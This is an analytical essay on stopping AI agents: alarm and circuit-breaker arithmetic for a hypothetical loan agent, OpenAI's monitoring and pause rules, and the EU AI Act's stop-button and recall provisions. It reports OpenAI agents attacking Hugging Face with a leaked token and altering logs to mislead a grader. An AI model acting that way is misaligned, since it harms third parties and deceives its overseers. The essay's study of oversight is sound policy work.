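Spending is the easiest signal for the bank to measure, because its payment system keeps the total and the agent cannot edit it. A spending limit connected to the order system would have caught Knight's fault early. But a spending limit misses any fault that leaves the total unchanged. If fraudulent applications crowd out honest ones, the agent may still pay out €1 million an hour. Wrongful refusals reduce spending, so an upper limit will never detect them. A lower limit will also miss them if the agent refuses more people in one district and fewer in another. A thief who obtained ten extra loans a day would add only 0.2 per cent to the total.

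Monitoring error rates, such as the share of record searches that fail or of payment orders that the bank rejects, catches broken connections and revoked keys but does little to detect poor judgement. Knight's unwanted orders were valid, and the exchanges accepted them. Similarly, a loan agent that a fraudster has talked into an approval runs without any technical error.

A third kind of signal is unusual tool use, such as a request to a new destination or an attempt to obtain a key. On 19 July an alert about unusual identity-related requests led OpenAI to its agents' activity, which it linked to the Hugging Face attack the next day. By then the agents had been back on the internet for eleven days. They were working through a service OpenAI had given them for installing software, so much of their traffic went to an expected destination. The loan agent has fewer tools and a more repetitive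 job, which should make odd behaviour stand out. But a borrower who deceives it only needs it to use its normal tools in the normal order.

The bank also has to decide whose activity to add together when it sets a limit. If the vendor ran ten copies of the agent and gave each a limit of €1.5 million an hour, together they could pay out €15 million before the last one tripped. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be working separately, and a limit on each would not have protected against the danger of roughly 1,200 agents pooling what they found.

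OpenAI now relies heavily on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the working text the model produces before it acts, which most deployers cannot easily collect. It checks this text and the model's tool use for signs of deception, cheating, data theft or attempts to get round safeguards. In July the text was often explicit. One agent described its own conduct as "attacking third-party HF using leaked token" and went on considering the plan. This monitoring works only if models keep writing down their plans. The agents also tried to alter their outputs and message logs to mislead the automated grader, though OpenAI reports that no attempt it found had changed the logs its monitors use.

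Using several signals together catches more faults but also produces more false alarms. If a bank watches 20 independent signals and each trips by mistake on 1 per cent of normal days, at least one will trip on 18 per cent of those days. The bank could instead require two signals to agree, which greatly reduces false alarms if the signals are independent, but often they won't be. A holiday sale, for example, would raise both loan payments and failed record searches without anything being wrong.

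### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the loan agent has a harmful fault on one day in 1,000, and an alarm sounds on 95 per cent of those days and 1 per cent of normal days. Over 100,000 days, the alarm will sound on 95 of the 100 fault days and 999 of the 99,900 normal days. Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, or about one in eleven, will be genuine. The alarm is accurate by most standards, but most of its alarms are false because normal days are so much more common than fault days.

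This gives a rule for when to stop. Let H be the harm that a stop avoids if the alarm is genuine, and let C be the cost of a needless stop, a halt of a system that was not causing harm or about to. If the bank stops at every alarm, 95 alarms in 1,094 save it H and 999 cost it C. Stopping is worthwhile on average if

95 × H > 999 × C, or H > 10.5 × C.

For the loan agent, suppose a needless stop lasts four hours while staff investigate, and each delayed applicant costs the bank €20 in lost business. About 1,670 people apply in four hours, so C is roughly €33,000 and H would have to exceed €350,000 to justify a stop. That equals 70 fraudulent loans of €5,000 if the bank recovers nothing. The agent would normally grant about 830 loans in that time, so a stop is worthwhile if the fault would make more than about one in twelve of them fraudulent. H includes only harm that the stop can still prevent,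 not loans paid out before the alarm, so a slow alarm makes even a correct stop less worthwhile.

The break-even figure depends far more on false alarms and on how common faults are than on how many faults the alarm catches:

| Fault days | Share of fault days that set off the alarm | Share of normal days that set it off | Genuine alarms | Harm avoided must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 1% | 8.7% | 10.5 × C |
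| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 1% | 9.1% | 10 × C |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 0.1% | 49% | 1.05 × C |
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 1% | 49% | 1.04 × C |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 1% | 0.9% | 105 × C |

Catching every fault barely changes the threshold, but cutting false alarms to a tenth lowers it tenfold. A tenfold rise in the fault rate also lowers it tenfold, and such a rise may be realistic for a newly released agent or one whose vendor has just changed its instructions. A bank could therefore reasonably set tight limits for the first weeks after an update and relax them later.

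These rates are assumptions, and the bank would have trouble measuring how often the breaker catches real faults. It can estimate the false alarm rate in a few months by letting the breaker record when it would have tripped, without restricting anything. But if faults occur on one day in 1,000, the bank might wait almost three years for the first, so it would have to plant faults in a test copy and hope that they resemble the ones that will occur.

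The bank bears most of the losses from needless stops, while wrongly refused applicants bear much of the harm when the agent goes wrong. A bank that counted only its own losses would underestimate H and set its limits too loosely, which is one argument for letting a supervisor see those limits.

A milder restriction can also be worthwhile at a lower level of harm. Holding payments costs less than halting the whole agent, because staff can release the money later and the agent can go on assessing applications. If a hold costs a fifth as much and prevents nearly all of the fraud, it is worthwhile at about a fifth of the harm. A hold would not help people whom the agent was wrongly refusing, however, so the restriction has to fit the fault that the signal detects.

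### Stopping first or checking first

When ten alarms in eleven are false, having a person check each one before anything stops would avoid needless shutdowns, but a real fault would continue during the check. The system could instead stop automatically and let the person decide whether to restart it. If the check takes half an hour either way, checking first risks half an hour of harm, and stopping first risks half an hour of needless downtime. The same ratio applies, so stopping first is better if the harm in that half hour would be more than 10.5 times the cost of the downtime. For the loan agent, that threshold is nine fraudulent loans.

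When most alarms are false, checking before stopping the system has another drawback, because staff who have dismissed ten in a row may dismiss the eleventh without looking. In an extreme case, nobody at Knight treated the 97 emails as warnings.

Under OpenAI's current procedure, staff investigate an alert before deciding whether to stop the activity. The company aims for its monitors to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also building software to end an evaluation if nobody answers the page, for example on a weekend.

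That default can make the pauses much more accurate. Suppose staff clear four out of five false alarms within the half hour and never dismiss a real one. Of the 1,094 alarms in the example, all 95 genuine ones and about 200 false ones would lead to a pause. About a third of pauses would then be justified, and the break-even ratio would fall from 10.5 to about 2. It is optimistic to assume that staff would never dismiss a real alarm, particularly late at night.

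Whether half an hour is short enough depends on how early the alert comes. According to OpenAI's timeline, on 11 July its agents finished building a malicious data file at 03:12 and uploaded it to Hugging Face at 04:35. Within three minutes, Hugging Face's server had opened the file and disclosed internal information, and by 05:04 the company's live credentials were on the agents' message board. An alert at 03:12 would have left staff plenty of time, but an alert at the upload would have given them only until 05:05, when the credentials were already on the board.

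OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If so, 30 minutes would have been more than enough. But OpenAI made this estimate after using what it learned from the attack to improve its monitors. Replaying a known incident also tests only whether an alarm catches faults. It does not show how often the alarm would sound on ordinary runs, which matters more, given the arithmetic above.

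In an August letter, Rep. Greg Casar's office (2026) requested the logs of the incident and asked, among other things, when OpenAI had fully stopped the agent. OpenAI's reply, which the office released on 2 September with *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), did not include the logs. Casar called the reply insufficient and objected in his own letter that OpenAI had not committed to safeguards that would guarantee no recurrence. Without the logs, Congress has to take OpenAI's estimate on trust.

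The 30-minute rule comes from the technical report OpenAI published in August. In its reply to Congress, OpenAI told Casar and fellow Democrat Doris Matsui that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities" and that it would watch its systems' actions more closely. This account comes from The Indian Express' *OpenAI developing automated shutdown capabilities for AI systems*, which relies on Reuters' reading of the letter. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) notes that OpenAI had already described this work in public, and that for now the process relies on people. OpenAI says it aims to build a tiered system with fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases.

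The arithmetic supports that aim for experiments like the ones in July. Pausing a test run needlessly wastes computing time and annoys researchers, while letting a real attack continue harms other companies, so H can easily exceed 10.5 times C. The aim is harder to justify for an agent that schedules hospital appointments, because a needless stop could hurt patients.

When an action can wait, an operator can check it without stopping the whole system. OpenAI's coding product has a mode in which a second model reviews any tool request that needs elevated permissions before the program carries it out, and blocks the request or asks the user if it is risky. After an alarm, the bank could similarly hold the agent's payments for half an hour while a clerk checked them. The agent would keep assessing applications, and if the alarm proved false, about 100 borrowers would get their money slightly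 late. The bank would need a separate hold for approval letters.

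## What the EU AI Act already requires

OpenAI chose its own 30-minute rule, and another firm could choose a slower one or none. The EU's AI Act limits that choice. It requires firms to build a way to stop high-risk systems, to suspend their use in some circumstances and to report serious incidents. Most of the duties on firms have yet to take effect. Public authorities can order firms to take systems and models off the market, but cannot shut them down themselves.

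### What applies now and what has been postponed

The Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The Official Journal published the regulation on 24 July, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that it took effect three days later. The recitals cite delays in technical standards, guidance and setting up national authorities.

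The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. The Omnibus postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain the stop-button requirement and the duties to correct and suspend. Incident reporting and the authorities' powers are in Chapter IX, which began to apply on time.

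| Provision | What it provides | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14(4)(e) | Providers build in a means of stopping a high-risk system | 2 December 2027 (listed uses) or 2 August 2028 (regulated products) |
| Article 20 | Providers correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaches the Act | Same dates |
| Article 26(5) | Deployers monitor the system, report risks and suspend use | Same dates |
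| Articles 72 and 73 | Providers of high-risk systems monitor them after release and report serious incidents | 2 August 2026 |
| Articles 79 to 83 | National authorities can order systems corrected, withdrawn or recalled | 2 August 2026 |
| Articles 88 to 94 and 101 | The Commission supervises general-purpose models and can fine their providers | 2 August 2026 |

The duties to monitor and report have formally been in force since August, but they cover only providers of high-risk systems, and the article that defines those systems has been postponed. The vendor of the loan agent could therefore reasonably argue that it has no duty to report incidents before December 2027.

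Some agents may stay exempt for longer. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to a high-risk system released before the starting date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. That test is fairly clear for a medical scanner, but a loan agent changes all the time, and the law does not specify which changes count. Replacing its model with a much more capable one looks significant and rewording its letters does not, but new instructions might or might not be. A bank that wants to keep the exemption also has a reason not to improve its agent. Read literally, the exemption covers everything in the Act except its outright bans, so a supervisor could have less power over an old loan agent than over an ordinary chatbot. Legislators can hardly have intended that, and a court might well read the exemption more narrowly.

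The Omnibus also moved AI in machinery almost entirely out of the Act. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery regulation by August 2028, so the rules for stopping an AI-controlled robot arm will come from machinery law.

### The stop button

Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to deliver a high-risk system in a way that lets the people overseeing it ignore, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state (European Commission, *Article 14*). For the loan agent, the power to reverse an output matters nearly as much as the button, because stopping the agent does not undo a wrongful refusal.

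The vendor has to provide these means, but the bank's staff use them. Article 14 allows the vendor to build the controls into the agent or to specify measures for the bank to implement. A button on the bank's screen would probably satisfy it, and so might written instructions for revoking the agent's keys. Article 26 requires the bank to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

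*Human oversight of AI systems*, a commentary in the legal newsletter *In Principle*, points out several limits to these requirements. The duty covers high-risk systems, not models, so the company that supplies the loan agent's model does not have to build a stop button. The measures need only be "appropriate and proportionate" to the risk. One of the Act's recitals, which help to interpret the law but are not binding by themselves, calls for constraints that the system cannot override and that keep it responsive to its human operator, but only "where appropriate".

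The commentary points out that the Act never expressly tells deployers to exercise oversight. Providers must make oversight possible, and deployers must follow the provider's instructions and choose suitable people. On a literal reading, a bank could buy an agent with a good stop button and assign nobody to watch it. The commentary rejects that reading. The provider's instructions must describe the oversight measures, so a bank that follows the instructions has to use those measures. Article 27 also requires certain deployers to describe how they carry out oversight when they assess a system's effect on fundamental rights, which would make little sense if oversight were optional. The commentary's reading seems better, but it depends on the provider having written proper instructions.

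Human overseers do not have to approve every decision. The Act expressly requires human verification before action only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where two people must separately confirm a match. Staff overseeing the loan agent can therefore check totals and samples, which is all the volume of applications allows. *In Principle* argues that software may help overseers but cannot replace their awareness of what the system is doing, and accepts that requiring this awareness could slow many systems down. On that view, a circuit breaker on the bank's payments would support the human overseer but would not by itself satisfy Article 14.

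The Act does not require circuit breakers. Article 15 mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways of making a high-risk system robust, but leaves the choice to the provider. EU financial law, by contrast, requires trading algorithms to have both order limits and a kill switch.

Scholars have noted that Article 14 is vague. Lena Enqvist's 2023 article on the draft Act puts the main questions about oversight in its title, "What, When and by Whom?", and Melanie Fink has written about the final version for a forthcoming commentary. Perez cites both in a review of about 130 sources. He complains that research on human oversight studies the roles people play in automated decisions but doesn't treat the stop itself as something the law has to design. He says Article 14 leaves open, among other things, who may stop the system, when, how to handle a system that evades the attempt, and who is accountable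 if nobody acts in time. Article 26 answers a little of this by requiring the bank to give its overseers authority. That would normally settle who inside the bank may stop the system, but not whether the vendor may stop it over the bank's objection.

A technical standard could supply much of the remaining detail. A firm that follows a harmonised standard listed in the Official Journal is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. For stop buttons, such a standard could say how quickly a system must halt, what counts as a safe state for unfinished work and how to test both. Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, have been drafting one, prEN 18229-1, that covers logging, transparency and human oversight. In July 2026 the European Union still described the Act's standards as delayed. The new dates apply whether or not the standards are ready, so if this one is delayed again,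 the vendor will have to decide what a safe state is and defend its answer to the supervisor.

### When a firm has to stop

A stop button makes it possible to halt a system, and Article 26(5) requires deployers to do so in some cases. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, if a deployer has reason to consider that using a system as instructed may create a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, and suspend use.

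The threshold is low, since a "reason to consider" that something "may" cause a risk is much weaker than proof. Read literally, it could apply to nearly every alarm. The alarm in the earlier example would sound about four times a year and be false ten times in eleven. If each alarm gave the bank a reason to consider that the agent was harming people, the bank would have to shut it down and notify its supervisor every time. A bank could plausibly argue that an unchecked alarm is not yet a reason and that "undue" delay leaves time for a quick check, but the Act sets no time limit for the check.

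In other respects the duty is narrower than it looks. If fraudsters trick the agent into approving bad loans, the bank itself bears most of the loss, so Article 26(5) does not clearly oblige it to stop using the agent, though it would have strong commercial reasons to. Article 26(5) is also written for deployers who follow the instructions. A bank that used the agent for something the instructions rule out would breach the separate duty to use the system as instructed.

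A financial institution can meet the duty to monitor an AI system by complying with the internal governance rules of financial services law. It must still stop the system when it finds a risk, because this concession covers only monitoring. Under Article 99, a deployer that breaches its duties faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The vendor has a parallel duty under Article 20. When it has reason to consider that its system breaches the Act, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and tell its deployers. If the system also presents a risk, the vendor must investigate the causes with the deployer that reported it and inform the authority. A vendor that hosts the loan agent can disable it in minutes, but one that installed it on the bank's own servers needs the bank's help.

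The vendor may also need help from the model company. Article 25(4), as the Omnibus rewrote it, requires the two to have a written agreement on the information, technical access and other assistance that the vendor needs to comply with the Act. The article does not mention stopping an AI system, but a vendor could use the agreement to require the model company to cancel this agent's access on request. The Omnibus also added a fine for breaching Article 25(4), so both sides have a reason to write the agreement properly.

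### A discriminatory loan agent, day by day

Suppose the vendor released the agent in January 2028, so all the duties apply. On Monday 6 March the bank's complaints desk finds that the agent refuses applicants from one ethnic minority twice as often as it refuses others with the same income and debts. This is very probably a serious incident, because it breaches EU rules against discrimination.

The bank must suspend the agent and inform the vendor and the authority. After a serious incident, it must inform the vendor first, then the authority and any others, according to the text on Springlex. The authority is the bank's ordinary financial supervisor unless the member state has chosen another body, because Article 74 gives financial supervisors this role for high-risk systems that banks use in their financial services.

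The remaining deadlines are in Chapter IX, which Hannes Snellman's *Post-market monitoring, information sharing, market surveillance* sets out article by article:

| Latest date | Who acts | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, or very soon after | Bank | Suspend the agent; inform the vendor, then the supervisor |
| As soon as it learns of the fault | Vendor | Correct or disable the agent, tell the other banks that use it, and investigate |
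| 21 March | Vendor | Report the serious incident to the supervisor |
| 28 March, if the report arrives on 21 March | Supervisor | Take appropriate measures |

The vendor must report as soon as it has established a link between the agent and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It has at most fifteen days, or ten if someone has died, and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", roughly one that harms people in several member states. An incident at a bank operating across borders might therefore put the vendor on the two-day deadline. The Act counts the days from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware, so the deadline may start running before the vendor knows of the incident. If the bank took a week to pass on the news, the vendor could have eight of the fifteen days left. The vendor can send an incomplete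 report first and the full one later.

These deadlines apply to reports and do not stop the agent. If the bank broke the law and left the agent running until the supervisor's final deadline, the agent would handle another 220,000 applications. The Act relies almost entirely on the bank to prevent this by suspending the agent promptly.

The vendor must also inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Revoking keys, freezing payments and copying the logs should not be a problem. Rewriting the agent's instructions to see whether the refusals stop could destroy the best evidence of why they happened, so the vendor should inform the authorities first.

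Once the supervisor has the report, it must inform the public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as a national equality body. Under the Omnibus these bodies can demand documents about the agent through the supervisor. Article 85 lets anyone who suspects a breach of the Act, including a refused applicant, complain to the authority, which must take the complaint into account. Article 86 entitles a person significantly affected by a high-risk system's decision to a clear explanation from the deployer. These explanations could show the pattern to borrowers who would otherwise each have seen only their own refusal.

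All this assumes that somebody notices the pattern. The vendor's post-market monitoring is meant to catch it, and Article 72 extends that monitoring, where relevant, to the agent's interactions with other AI systems. This is useful for loan agents, which may soon read applications written by customers' own agents. The Commission no longer has to impose a standard template for the monitoring plan, but it must issue guidance to the industry with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for credit scoring begin.

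### Can a public authority stop a running system?

Perez faults the Act for leaving open who may stop a system. A stronger criticism is that no public authority can operate the stop button, which is correct as far as the button itself goes. Article 14 gives the button to the overseers the bank appoints, and no provision gives a public supervisor a key, a password or a connection to the agent.

Authorities can order a recall, which under Article 3(16) includes "disabling the use" of a system, so it reaches agents that are already running. Under Article 79, an authority with sufficient reason to think a system presents a risk must evaluate whether it complies with the Act. If the system does not comply, the authority must require the firm to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the firm fails to act, the authority itself prohibits, restricts, withdraws or recalls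 the system. In Principle notes that, read literally, the power covers any AI system, not only high-risk ones.

The reply is correct, but the power is slow. If the supervisor spent two weeks evaluating the loan agent and then allowed the maximum of 15 working days, five weeks would pass, in which the agent would handle 350,000 applications. The supervisor can set a much shorter period, but the Act still expects an evaluation first. That is reasonable for a faulty product that has not reached the shops, but less suitable for an agent that makes seven decisions a minute.

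Until December 2027, Article 79 is also harder to use against a loan agent, because it depends on a breach of the Act and most of the rules that a loan agent could breach do not yet apply. The bans on certain practices and most of the transparency duties already apply, but an ordinary loan agent that discriminates may break neither. The supervisor might instead use its general powers over products that present a serious risk under the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation, which Article 74 extends to AI systems. It could also rely on banking law.

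The supervisor can address an order to either the bank or the vendor, since both are operators under the Act. The bank is the better choice because it controls the payment queue and most of the keys. The cloud host does not clearly count as an operator, so if the vendor were abroad and ignored the order, the supervisor would have no obvious way under Article 79 to make the host turn off the server. This matters little for the bank's agent, which cannot make payments without the bank's systems. It would matter much more for an agent that holds its own accounts and serves customers directly from a foreign server.

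Three other provisions widen the power. Article 82 obliges the firm to remove the risk from a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous. Article 80 covers systems that the provider has wrongly declared not to be high-risk. Article 83 lets an authority act on paperwork alone, for example if the vendor has not registered the agent or has no technical documentation. If the vendor does not fix the problem, the authority must restrict, prohibit, withdraw or recall the system, so an agent that works perfectly could be taken off the market. Missing documents are easier to prove than discrimination, so a stop order based on them is quicker to justify.

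A single national supervisor can set off the withdrawal of an AI agent across the EU. An authority that restricts a system under Article 79 must notify the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified and the other member states must also take restrictive measures. If any of them objects, the Commission decides within six months of the original notification whether the measure is justified. The firm can defend itself throughout.

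When one company makes both the model and the agent, the Omnibus gives the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, exclusive power over that company as the system's provider. The exception is for systems that financial institutions themselves provide, so it doesn't cover a technology company that sells to banks. If the model company had built the loan agent, the AI Office would supervise the company and the financial supervisor would still supervise the bank. A national authority that wanted action against the company would have to ask the AI Office, which has up to four months to say whether it will act. The financial supervisor could still order the bank to stop using the agent, which would again be faster.

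The AI Office has stronger enforcement powers. It can order a firm to keep all data and documents the Office needs to assess compliance, which would help preserve evidence after a stop. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover on a firm that ignores its orders. For a company with a turnover of €3.65 billion a year, the maximum is €500,000 a day. These penalties make delay expensive, but an owner willing to pay them could keep the agent running.

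### Stopping a general-purpose model

A fault in the model may affect every system built on it. Article 88 gives only the Commission the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, so national authorities cannot act against the model company for breaking them. They can ask the Commission to step in, and the vendor can lodge a complaint. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level.

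The Commission can demand documents and, if these are not enough, evaluate the model, including through access to its source code. Article 93 of the Act also lets the Commission ask the provider, "where necessary and appropriate", to comply with its duties, to reduce a systemic risk (a large-scale risk from the most capable models), or to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model".

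Article 93 sets a more specific evidence requirement for risk-reduction measures than for withdrawal or recall, the harshest measure. Before requesting steps to reduce a risk, the Commission needs an evaluation that has raised serious and substantiated concern. For a withdrawal or recall, the article requires only that the measure be necessary and appropriate, though general principles of EU law would still require it to be proportionate.

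Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a requested measure up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, which sets out the procedure for these fines, clarifies that the Commission can request measures before it opens proceedings. The Commission must hear the provider before imposing a fine.

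The Act defines recall only for AI systems, so it is less clear what recalling a model would involve. If the model company runs the model on its own servers, it can shut off access for everyone in the EU. If it has published the model for anyone to download, it cannot shut off the copies, and the national supervisor would have to deal with the vendor and the bank in the usual way.

The Commission intends to try dialogue first and to use its formal powers if dialogue does not resolve its concerns. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that the AI Office prefers "technical compliance dialogues" and may intensify them now that it has those powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes restriction, withdrawal and recall as the most extreme measures available, and notes that the Commission can make commitments a provider offers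 during a dialogue legally binding. For instance, a provider might promise to block a dangerous use to keep its model on the market.

By early October 2026, the Commission had held these powers for only two months, and neither of the year's two best-known stops involved them. The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two models in June, before the powers took effect, and Hugging Face itself ended the July attack on its systems.

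Model companies have also accepted a stopping rule through the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary document that helps signatories show they comply with the Act. Under Measure 4.2 of its safety and security chapter, a signatory develops, releases or uses a model only if it has judged the systemic risks acceptable. If they are not acceptable, or soon will not be, it has to take measures such as holding back, restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model, then reassess the risks before proceeding. This goes further than Article 93 because it can halt a model before release and without a request from the Commission, but it is weaker in that each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. The EU describes the codes as having "limited legal effect" in the recitals to the Omnibus.

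Neither Article 93 nor Measure 4.2 deals with the firms that have built on the model. If the Commission had the loan agent's model withdrawn, the bank might not find out until the agent stopped responding. Only the bank's contract with the vendor, or the vendor's contract with the model company, could entitle the bank to a warning.

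## The case EU legal scholars make for intervention at system level

The AI Act provides for stopping AI at two levels, which Perez considers poorly integrated. Providers must build a stop button into each high-risk system, and authorities can take a system or model off the market. Neither measure fits a fault that arises from the interaction of several agents, each of which may be working as its provider intended. Some legal scholars in Europe now want regulators to look at the whole group of interacting agents, but they say much less about who should be able to halt it.

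### What the scholars ask for

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, study failures that spread through many AI systems at once. They want EU law to recognise more of these failures, count harm to whole groups, and connect the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Their September 2025 draft, which sets out these reforms, contains no kill switch or circuit breaker.

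Hacker and Holweg (2026) come closer in their April working paper, *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*. They write that agents' ability to act across many outside systems "necessitates a fundamental shift in oversight toward the orchestration layer". Their concrete proposal is milder. Deployers of autonomous agents in high-risk uses would have to follow an oversight protocol with a minimum frequency of reviews, a defined scope and a written record of the results. They do not say that a bad result must lead to a halt, and they see "no major urgency for regulatory reform".

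Gardhouse and colleagues are the most critical of current law. They argue that occasional checks do not give regulators the tools to oversee agents and, "where necessary, intervene in their actions". They are concerned with what public authorities can do, whereas Hacker and Holweg mainly want to change what deployers do.

| Work | What it asks for | Who would be bound | Place of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
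| Hacker and colleagues | A broader legal concept of systemic risk; coordinated supervision | Mainly model companies and large platforms | None in the proposals |
| Hacker and Holweg | Scheduled, documented reviews of high-risk agents | Deployers | Left to the deployer's existing duties |
| Gardhouse and colleagues | A change of course on monitoring and enforcement | Policymakers and regulators | Regulators should have the means to intervene |

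Perez proposes legal duties to make agents stoppable, as part of a wider reform plan. The other scholars do not argue for compulsory stops directly, so the case has to be inferred from their premises. Hacker and Holweg accept several of these premises but do not conclude that stops should be compulsory.

### What "system level" means

Suppose the vendor rebuilds the loan agent as a team in which one agent reads the application, another scores it, a third checks the score, a fourth writes the letter, and a supervising model assigns the work. Hacker and Holweg expect agents to work in such groups, mostly because small agents cost less to build and test and are easier to reuse.

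The scholars describe coordinating software that divides a job into steps, picks an agent for each, keeps a shared memory, resolves conflicts between agents and checks their work. It can also pause for human approval, send easy tasks to cheaper models, and retry tasks that fail or get stuck in a loop.

The bank could intervene at several of these functions. It could require human approval for every letter while the other agents kept running, or it could stop sending work to the scoring agent. Intervening in one model may achieve nothing. If the reading agent recorded monthly income as annual income in the shared memory, every later agent would use the wrong figure, and a new scoring model would make the same bad decisions as the old one.

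The coordinating software's retry function can undo a halt by passing a stopped agent's work to a substitute. A system-level stop therefore has to signal to that software that the halt is deliberate.

When a model handles the coordination, the orchestration layer becomes less predictable. Stops are then more reliable at the tools, where ordinary software can still block a request.

"System" also has a narrower legal meaning. Each AI system has a provider under the Act, but a group of agents from several firms may have no provider. Gardhouse and colleagues make the related criticism that rules built around separate models or systems will probably miss risks that arise when agents are deployed in the real world. On their view, moving regulation from the model to the system would still leave some of those risks unaddressed.

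### Four levels of systemic risk

Economists use "systemic risk" to mean the risk that an entire system breaks down, rather than just parts of it. In the bank runs of the 1930s, local failures set off others across the financial system. Hacker and colleagues apply this idea to AI and argue that the law should address how failures spread as well as what any one model can do. They describe four levels at which failures can occur. In the table, the lending examples and the last column apply their scheme to loan agents.

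| Level | Example from Hacker and colleagues | Example in lending | What a halt would have to reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | One leading model carries the same bias into hiring, lending and content moderation | Thirty banks score applicants with one model and refuse the same people | The model, or every bank's connection to it |
| Several models | Institutions with similarly trained models react alike and worsen market swings | Different banks' models cut lending to one region in the same week | Many systems with different owners |
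| Model and platform | Grok produced sexual images of people without their consent, at scale, on the platform X | A comparison site's AI steers borrowers to whichever lender approves fastest | The platform's recommendations as well as the model |
| Model and institution | Predictive policing turns old bias into new decisions about where police go | Past refusals count against applicants in later decisions | The lender's use of its own records |

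Hacker and colleagues give four criteria for calling a risk systemic: the scale of the harm, whether it exceeds the sum of the harms to individuals, whether it may be irreversible, and whether complex connections let it spread unpredictably.

A collective harm can exceed the sum of the individual harms. Suppose every bank wrongly refuses one creditworthy applicant in 20. If the banks make their mistakes independently, three banks will all refuse the same creditworthy applicant about once in 8,000 cases. If all three use the same model and it repeats its mistake, this happens once in 20 cases. Each bank's error rate is the same in both situations, so a supervisor who inspected one bank at a time would see no difference.

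The AI Act defines systemic risk more narrowly. The risk has to be specific to "high-impact capabilities", those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale through the products built on the model. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

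Hacker and colleagues think the link to the most advanced models is a mistake, because an older or smaller model can do widespread damage if enough firms depend on it. In the draft they add that a model could lose its status merely because competitors had released better ones, even if its users and faults had not changed. They would prefer a fairly stable threshold, but acknowledge that the Commission's AI Office has rejected a fixed one.

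The definition of systemic risk matters for stopping AI systems because the Commission can require a model company to reduce a risk only if that risk is systemic. Biased lending, for example, might not qualify. On the reading that Hacker and colleagues expect to prevail, a risk is systemic only if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in others. In their draft, they concluded that large-scale discrimination meets this test, but conceded that the evidence on whether bias grows with model size is mixed. A broader definition would give the Commission more grounds to intervene, even without a new power to halt AI systems.

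### Is systemic risk too vague a basis for a halt?

Many scholars find the concept too vague to regulate with. Hacker and colleagues review this criticism at length. Griffin argues that turning such broad terms into concrete measures involves value judgements and power struggles between regulators, companies and civil society. Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario point out that engineers, social scientists and lawyers can each model the same risk in legitimate but incompatible ways, and that regulators have no principled method for reconciling them. Palumbo worries on constitutional grounds that a vague term gives whoever interprets it a great deal of political discretion.

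In the draft, Hacker and colleagues partly defend the looseness of the term. They argue that technology changes faster than legislation, so a deliberately open term lets the law cover risks that legislators did not foresee. That is a reasonable defence of a duty to assess risks, because a company can investigate a vaguely described danger and explain its conclusions. It works much less well for a circuit breaker, which needs a numerical threshold. The four criteria could help a regulator explain why thirty banks using the same model are worrying, but they don't set the number of identical refusals that should halt it.

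A legal duty to build stops could avoid the term altogether by applying to any agent that can do certain things, such as move other people's money, delete records or change software on other people's computers. An inspector can check whether an agent has these permissions by looking at its access keys. The duty would miss some agents that cause harm only by what they say and would cover some harmless ones, but firms would know in advance whether it applied to them.

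### The argument for built-in stops

Put at its strongest, the argument runs as follows:

1. Harm can arise from the way agents interact.
2. Assessment before release cannot foresee that harm.
3. Human overseers are too slow to catch it.
4. Monitoring that only reports harm cannot prevent it.
5. The law should therefore require means of intervention built into the system.

The scholars' texts support weaker versions of most of these claims. Hacker and Holweg, for example, say that real-time human monitoring may become infeasible, not that human oversight has failed. The weaker versions still support a legal duty, but for fewer agents.

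### Harm that no single agent causes

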